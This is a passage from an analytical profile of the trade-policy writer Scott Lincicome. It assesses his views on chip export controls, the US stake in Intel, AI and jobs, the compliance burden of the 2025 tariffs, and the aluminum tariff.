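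In 2022 and 2023 the Biden administration imposed export controls that restricted sales of advanced chips to China. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* explains that Nvidia and its rival AMD then designed chips to stay just within the limits. Lincicome has said little about whether these controls are wise. In the 2023 column he wrote that limiting "highly advanced or sensitive technology in China might make some sense", but he objected that the CHIPS Act went much further by barring subsidized companies from significant expansion in China for ten years.

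Lincicome had used China's chip industry as an example of failed industrial policy. In 2021 he and Zhu wrote that most experts put Chinese producers "decades behind" the world's best. They also gave a narrower estimate, that the surviving manufacturers were two to three generations behind American ones. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) reported that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was making 7-nanometer chips and nearing 5, while TSMC was at 2 (smaller numbers mean newer technology). SMIC was therefore about three generations behind, since TSMC's run 7, 5, 3 and 2. "Decades" was an exaggeration, and one Chinese company was already making memory chips comparable to those of its Korean rivals.

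In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain restricted chips to China if they paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. According to *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong 2026), Trump announced a 25 percent rate for a more advanced Nvidia chip in December and imposed it by proclamation in January 2026. Dong considers the payments an illegal tax because Congress never authorized them.

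Lincicome opposes this arrangement but mentions it only briefly, as an example of government pressure on companies. A separate Cato Institute post discusses its legality. The security argument for it is weak because a 15 percent payment doesn't make it safer to sell a chip that would help China's military, and there is no security reason to block the sale of a chip that wouldn't.

### The government's stake in Intel

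Lincicome has objected most strongly to the government's purchase of about 10 percent of Intel, also in August 2025. Most of the $8.9 billion price was CHIPS Act money already promised to the company. PBS's *Trump says Intel has agreed to give U.S. a stake* reported that another $3.2 billion of it came from the Secure Enclave program. The government paid $20.47 a share against a market price of $24.80, a total discount of about $1.9 billion at other shareholders' expense.

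Supporters replied that the stake was passive, with no board seat. Tierney (2025), in *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, noted that the government had agreed to vote as management directed and had dropped the conditions on its grants. Dropping them freed Intel from the kind of rules Lincicome had criticized in 2023. Lincicome answered in the Cato Institute's *Intel Again, Unfortunately* that Trump had gained the stake by threatening the chief executive's job, and that informal pressure would continue. He predicted that other companies would buy from Intel to please the president and that the government would take more stakes.

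A year later, much of this had happened. In *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, Lincicome (2026) counted 31 government equity deals. He cited reports that officials had pressed Apple to have Intel make chips for it while Apple was seeking a tariff exemption, which it received. In June 2026 Trump announced a deal between the two companies, but it was still unconfirmed in August.

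The share price is harder for Lincicome to explain. It rose more than sixfold in ten months, then fell almost 40 percent, but was still over three times its starting level. He attributes a good part of the rise to political favor, though he admits that the chief executive's turnaround plan has had some success. He also calls the taxpayers' gain an illusion because the government is unlikely to sell. But he wants Congress to require a sale, which would make the gain real at anything near the August price.

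### The Taiwan problem

The technology analyst Ben Thompson agreed with Lincicome about all the drawbacks of the Intel deal but still supported it. In Stratechery's *U.S. Intel*, he argued that the United States depends on advanced chips from factories within easy reach of Chinese missiles. According to AEI's *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, the risk of a long crisis or war has risen under Xi Jinping.

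Companies have little reason to pay for protection against a loss that falls mostly on others. Suppose a phone maker saves $1 billion a year by buying chips from Taiwan, and the risk of losing that supply costs it an average of $500 million a year. It will keep buying there, even if the same risk costs the rest of the country another $2 billion a year. ITIF's *Computer Chips vs. Potato Chips* (2022) therefore argues that the government should identify and support the industries the country needs for its security.

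Thompson supports the government stake because he thinks it makes Intel's promise to stay in business believable. Intel needs a large outside customer to pay for its next generation of chips, but no customer will design a chip for Intel's factories if Intel might close them. He also argues that if Intel gave up, a new company would need decades to catch up, and TSMC's American factories might not be able to operate without their headquarters and engineers in Taiwan.

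Lincicome hasn't answered this directly. Thompson complained that Lincicome's social media posts on the deal never mentioned China or Taiwan, and Lincicome's 2026 column doesn't discuss Taiwan either. In both columns from August 2025, he said other policies could meet the country's security needs but didn't name them. He had earlier objected that factories take years to build and that subsidies would add only one or two percentage points of world capacity. These objections are relevant but incomplete, because Thompson is mainly worried about the 2030s, which leaves time to build, and a small share of world capacity could still cover the most essential uses.

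The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and co-authors (2024) accept that the supply of chips is vulnerable, but think the CHIPS Act's subsidies won't fix this and may make Taiwan less safe by weakening its most important industry. Thompson himself sees "a very good chance" that the Intel stake will fail, and he doesn't make the comparison with the cost of the alternatives that the Friedmans' test would require.

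Intel's business making chips for outside customers was still losing money in August 2026. If the Apple deal goes ahead, Lincicome and Thompson will probably interpret it differently. Lincicome sees such orders as a drawback of the stake, because political pressure may lead American companies to choose worse chips. Thompson thinks Intel needs those orders, even forced ones, to learn how to make better chips.

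## Columns and public commentary

Lincicome wrote for general readers long before he joined Cato's staff. He kept a personal blog while practicing law, and in October 2011 he posted every two or three days, mostly about trade and often sarcastically.

In the post *Political Litmus Tests, ctd* (October 30, 2011), Lincicome explained why a candidate's position on free trade strongly influences Lincicome's vote. Politicians who support free trade turn down money from companies and unions that want protection, put up with attacks on their patriotism, and defend a policy the public dislikes. He took this as a sign that they put facts and principle first. Politicians who oppose free trade, he wrote, either don't understand the law and economics or are ignoring them to win votes.

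A candidate's position on free trade is a poor test of character. A candidate can accept that trade makes the country richer and still think the losses to particular towns matter more. And supporting free trade takes little courage in a state that depends on soybean exports.

A post from October 12 of that year is better and shows his experience reading statutes. Congress was about to approve trade agreements with South Korea, Colombia and Panama, along with a separate bill to expand aid for workers displaced by trade. Lincicome noticed that the Korean bill and the aid bill amended the same line of customs law in opposite directions. The line set the "merchandise processing fee", a small customs charge on imports. From 2016 the aid bill would set the fee at 0.174 percent and the Korean bill at 0.3464 percent, so an importer would owe either $174 or $346 on a $100,000 shipment. Congress's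 budget office had counted $600 million in savings for importers from the lower fee and $4.3 billion in revenue from the higher one. Both couldn't happen, and Lincicome guessed that importers wouldn't get the savings.

He also designed a T-shirt about tariffs that went viral, and he discussed it on The Lobby Shop, a Washington podcast.

### *Capitolism*

Lincicome's newsletter for The Dispatch, *Capitolism*, began on September 8, 2020, soon after he left his law firm. In *Welcome to Capitolism*, The Dispatch promised at least one issue a week, and by July 2024 the newsletter came out every Wednesday, according to the magazine's sign-up page, *Newsletters*. In the first issue, Lincicome (2020) said he would usually write a main column on one subject, followed by shorter items such as a chart of the week, a strange product and links to other people's work. He said he thought freer markets were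 usually better, but promised to look at studies that challenged his biases.

Lincicome's columns also covered subjects other than trade. In the early months of *Capitolism*, he graded President Trump's economic record and explained Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In a June 2024 issue, he suggested that remote work might help struggling places where decades of federal programs had not.

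### An issue on AI and jobs

*What if AI Means More Jobs, Not Fewer?*, a mid-2025 column in The Dispatch, is a good example of how Lincicome builds his columns. He starts with a worry from that week's news, here that hiring pauses at several large companies were the first sign of mass unemployment from AI. He recalls that he doubted such predictions in early 2023 and that unemployment was still low. Then he gives several reasons why AI might increase the demand for workers, supporting each with research and examples.

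His best evidence is research on what employers had done so far. In one paper, economists found that many firms were using AI for tasks that people used to do, but few had changed the size of their staff. Of those that had, slightly more had added staff than cut it. In another paper, researchers found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation.

Lincicome's examples are weaker. The Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than when people began predicting that AI would replace them, but that is one employer, and it may have had more patients to scan. In software, he accepts that AI seems to have replaced many entry-level programmers, but answers that the industry added far more software developers. Developers' median pay in 2023 was $132,270, against $99,700 for programmers. That is good news for the industry, but laid-off programmers don't automatically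 become developers, just as the jobs that returned after the China shock went to different people.

He then argues that AI makes expensive services cheap enough for new customers and new businesses. His example is Valuable, an app that prices an antique from a photograph and that, he discloses, a friend of his created. He says that doing the same searches without AI would have taken rooms full of people working around the clock. So the app is clearly a new service, but it is less clear that it creates many jobs.

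The last reason is that AI will help people live longer and healthier lives, and a larger population means more customers. This is true, but it also means more people looking for work, so the number of jobs could rise a good deal without making it any easier to find one.

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is less confident. Tawil thinks that AI could hollow out jobs, change them gradually, create new ones or do all of these at once, and that the case for acting now doesn't depend on knowing which. Lincicome's evidence can't rule out the first possibility, because it comes from tools that firms were using by early 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. He does limit his claim to AI "in its currently foreseeable form", so the claim depends heavily on what counts as foreseeable. His historical argument, that people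 have feared machines for centuries and been wrong each time, also assumes that AI will leave as much for people to do as earlier machines did.

Lincicome has written much less about AI than about trade. On regulation, he does little more in this issue than warn that people and governments who want to stop progress are a bigger danger than the technology. He mentions data centers mainly as a source of construction jobs.

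### A toaster from Vietnam

Lincicome's legal experience is most useful in his commentary on the 2025 tariffs. That August, as President Trump's new country-by-country rates took effect, he discussed them with the conservative commentator Bill Kristol in *Scott Lincicome on Trump's New Tariff Regime* (Conversations with Bill Kristol, 2025). Most economists were estimating the tariffs' effect on prices and growth. Lincicome said he liked that work but that it left out what importers now had to do, which he explained using the example of a toaster from Vietnam.

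American importers are liable for tariffs. If a company importing toasters from Vietnam gets the amount wrong, customs officials or the Justice Department pursue that company, not the factory. Before 2025, the company could look up toasters in the tariff code, ask customs for a ruling if the category was unclear, and then pay the same rate on every shipment.

Under the new system, the importer had to add up several charges. Suppose the toaster is worth $20 at the border, including $5 of steel, and the rates are round numbers. An ordinary tariff of 5 percent on the full value is $1. A 20 percent tariff on Vietnamese goods, charged on the $15 that isn't steel, adds $3. The 50 percent steel tariff, charged on the steel, adds $2.50. The importer owes $6.50 instead of $1, and has to find out from the factory how much of the toaster's value is steel to calculate it.

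Chinese parts make the tariff harder to calculate. The Trump administration wanted to charge more for Chinese content in goods from other countries, which it called "transshipment". Lincicome objected that the word legally refers to a fraud in which someone relabels a Chinese product and sends it on. If $4 worth of the toaster's wiring and plastic is Chinese and carries an extra 20 percent, the importer's bill rises by 80 cents, to $7.30. If officials treat the whole toaster as Chinese and add 20 percent to everything but the steel, the bill rises by $3, to $9.50. Customs had not yet issued formal guidance on how to work out these charges, and Lincicome said that even professional customs brokers didn't know.

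Large companies such as General Motors or Airbus can cope with tariffs because they have specialists to do the paperwork and factories in several countries, so they can move some production to wherever the tariff is lowest. A small importer often owns a design and pays a single foreign factory to make it, so it has no other factory to move production to. Lincicome described a business whose tariff bill goes from $5,000 to $150,000, and a fine for mistakes could double that. Such a business can't issue shares or bonds to get through a bad year. The owner takes out a bank loan or a second mortgage, and the business closes when that money runs out.

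Small sellers also lost the "de minimis" exception, which had let in packages worth up to $800 without tariffs or most of the paperwork. Congress created it for tourists bringing home souvenirs and later extended it to online orders, because collecting such small sums took more work than the revenue justified. Lincicome thought Trump had no power to end it on his own.

Faster tariff changes made all of this worse. The tariffs of Trump's first term took about two years to go from announcement to collection, and companies could comment on the lists or ask for a year's exemption while they changed suppliers. In 2025, some rates on Chinese goods changed within days. Aircraft and car manufacturers can't respond that fast because they have to test a new supplier's parts and often get a regulator's approval.

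Lincicome is convincing about the burden but can't say how large it is. He expected economists to find a way to measure it eventually, and he argued that the ruin of a lawful business matters even if it never shows up in national statistics. That is a fair point about justice, but he doesn't establish whether there were a few thousand such businesses or a few hundred thousand.

### How his forecasts have held up

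In the same conversation, Lincicome thought the courts might well strike down the tariffs Trump had imposed under IEEPA, the emergency powers law. He warned that the president could then rebuild much of the system under five other laws, though more slowly and less completely. This is close to what happened. The Supreme Court rejected the tariffs, and according to the policy journal American Affairs, the administration replaced them with a temporary 10 percent tariff on nearly all imports under Section 122, another trade law, while it prepared more durable ones. The Court of International Trade then ruled this tariff unlawful too, but did not block it for every importer.

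Lincicome's forecasts about tariffs were modest. He told Conversations with Bill Kristol that they weren't "economic armageddon" and would make everything a little bit worse. He also cited investment banks' expectation that tariffs would raise the general price level by about one percent by January 2026. Two months after the interview, the columnist Matthew Lynn accused economists of having wrongly predicted surging inflation and a deep recession. In Cafe Hayek's *Responding to Matthew Lynn on Economists on Tariffs* (2025), an economist replied that a few had exaggerated but most had not, since trade is a fairly small part of the American economy. Lynn's charge doesn't fit Lincicome, but a forecast that things will be slightly worse than they would have been is hard to prove wrong, because nobody can observe the economy without the tariffs. Lincicome told Kristol that this same problem makes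 free trade hard to defend in politics.

### The case for the tariffs, and his replies

Lincicome, of the Cato Institute, debated Jeff Ferry at Hofstra University about the effect of Trump's tariffs on American consumers, businesses and the rest of the world. Ferry was an economist at the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs.

Oren Cass, founder of the think tank American Compass, is another prominent supporter of the tariffs. According to a hostile Washington Examiner article, *What Oren Cass’s new essay gets wrong about the economy*, Cass expects protection to revive American manufacturing. He hopes for a return to the decades after the Second World War, when one factory wage could support a family. On this view, better work is worth paying somewhat higher prices for.

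Lincicome argues that tariffs hurt manufacturers. In a live interview in mid-2025, which The UnPopulist published as *Free Trade Is Flourishing, Just Not in America*, he said that about 50 percent of American imports are things that American manufacturers use to make other things. He added that about a third of trade takes place within individual companies, as when Airbus's American factory buys parts from Airbus in France, and that 80 percent of American manufacturing workers work for firms that import and export.

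The first figure is the most damaging to Cass's case, because a tariff on steel raises costs for everyone who makes things out of steel. Lincicome said that the steel and aluminum tariffs of Trump's first term created perhaps 1,000 jobs and eliminated 70,000 elsewhere in manufacturing. The figure for trade within companies is less decisive. Airbus will pay the tariff this year, as Lincicome says, but Greer, the US Trade Representative, expects companies to move production to the United States over time. The 80 percent figure is weak evidence by itself, since a firm that exports some products may want protection for others.

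Lincicome's reply to Greer's point, as he told Kristol, is that a factory is a thirty-year investment, and nobody will spend a billion dollars on one to avoid a tariff that the courts may cancel within a year. This is a good argument against tariffs that a president imposes by decree and keeps changing. It would be much weaker against a tariff that Congress passed and companies expected to last, which is the kind a consistent supporter of protection ought to want. Even that tariff would still raise the cost of materials.

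Lincicome was too sweeping about the trade deficit when he told The UnPopulist that no real economist believes tariffs can turn a deficit into a surplus. Greer has since reported a smaller goods deficit. It is still far from a surplus, but Lincicome would need to explain the decline.

The rest of the interview was about politics. During Trump's first term, companies could apply for exemptions from some tariffs, and economists found that companies that had donated to Republicans were much more likely to get one than those that had donated to Democrats. Tariffs on nearly everything give the president far more exemptions to hand out. Lincicome mentioned Apple's exemption for smartphones, but said there was not yet clear evidence of more corruption than before. He also described a first-term hearing at which the government's lawyer wouldn't answer when a judge asked whether peanut butter could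 be a threat to national security under Section 232.

Congress gave presidents these powers because it didn't trust itself to resist lobbyists, and Lincicome thinks the arrangement worked for about 70 years. Taking them back is difficult because a president can veto the attempt, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

### Aluminum, and *The Washington Post*

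Lincicome also writes for Bloomberg Opinion. In March 2026, when war in Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, he argued in *The world's dumbest tariff has been revealed* that a tariff meant to protect national security had made the aluminum supply less secure.

The United States imports about 60 percent of the aluminum it uses, mainly because smelting takes a lot of electricity. Canada has cheap hydroelectric power and was long the largest supplier. In 2025 Trump raised the tariff to 50 percent and ended exemptions for allies, and Canadian producers began selling elsewhere. Within a few months Aluminerie Alouette, North America's largest smelter, increased the share of its output sold to Europe from 4 to 57 percent. American buyers turned to the Persian Gulf, and the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain came to supply almost a quarter of the country's raw aluminum imports before the war stopped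 the shipments.

This is one of his best columns, because he judges the tariff by its supporters' own standard. It is mostly an argument against taxing Canadian aluminum, though, since a tariff that exempted Canada would have avoided much of the harm he describes. He also notes that three smelters had closed in recent years despite protection, and that only four were still operating. But the 50 percent rate was less than a year old, and by his account the one new smelter under development won't open before 2030, so it was too early to say that the higher rate had failed to attract investment.

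Electricity is the more lasting obstacle. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that replacing imported aluminum would take as much generating capacity as Nevada has. Lincicome noted that data centers and chip factories need that power too, and that competition for electricity from AI companies and other valuable industries had already helped make US smelting uneconomical.

In a letter to a newspaper the next month, Carrillo Obregon and Lincicome (2026) answered a writer named Rahe, who preferred tariffs to income taxes as less intrusive on people's lives. They agreed that income taxes are intrusive, but replied that imports are far too small a tax base for tariffs to replace them. They also objected that people don't notice paying tariffs, since hidden costs let bad policies survive for decades.

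Cato Institute's *Scott Lincicome Named Regular Washington Post Opinion Contributor* (2026) announced on September 23, 2026, that he would write regularly for the newspaper. *Capitolism* had apparently ended by then. It was missing from The Dispatch's *Newsletters* in May 2026, and there is no sign that it returned after the Post appointment. Lincicome stayed with the magazine, which in June named him as one of several writers of Dispatch Markets, a free weekly newsletter about economic growth.
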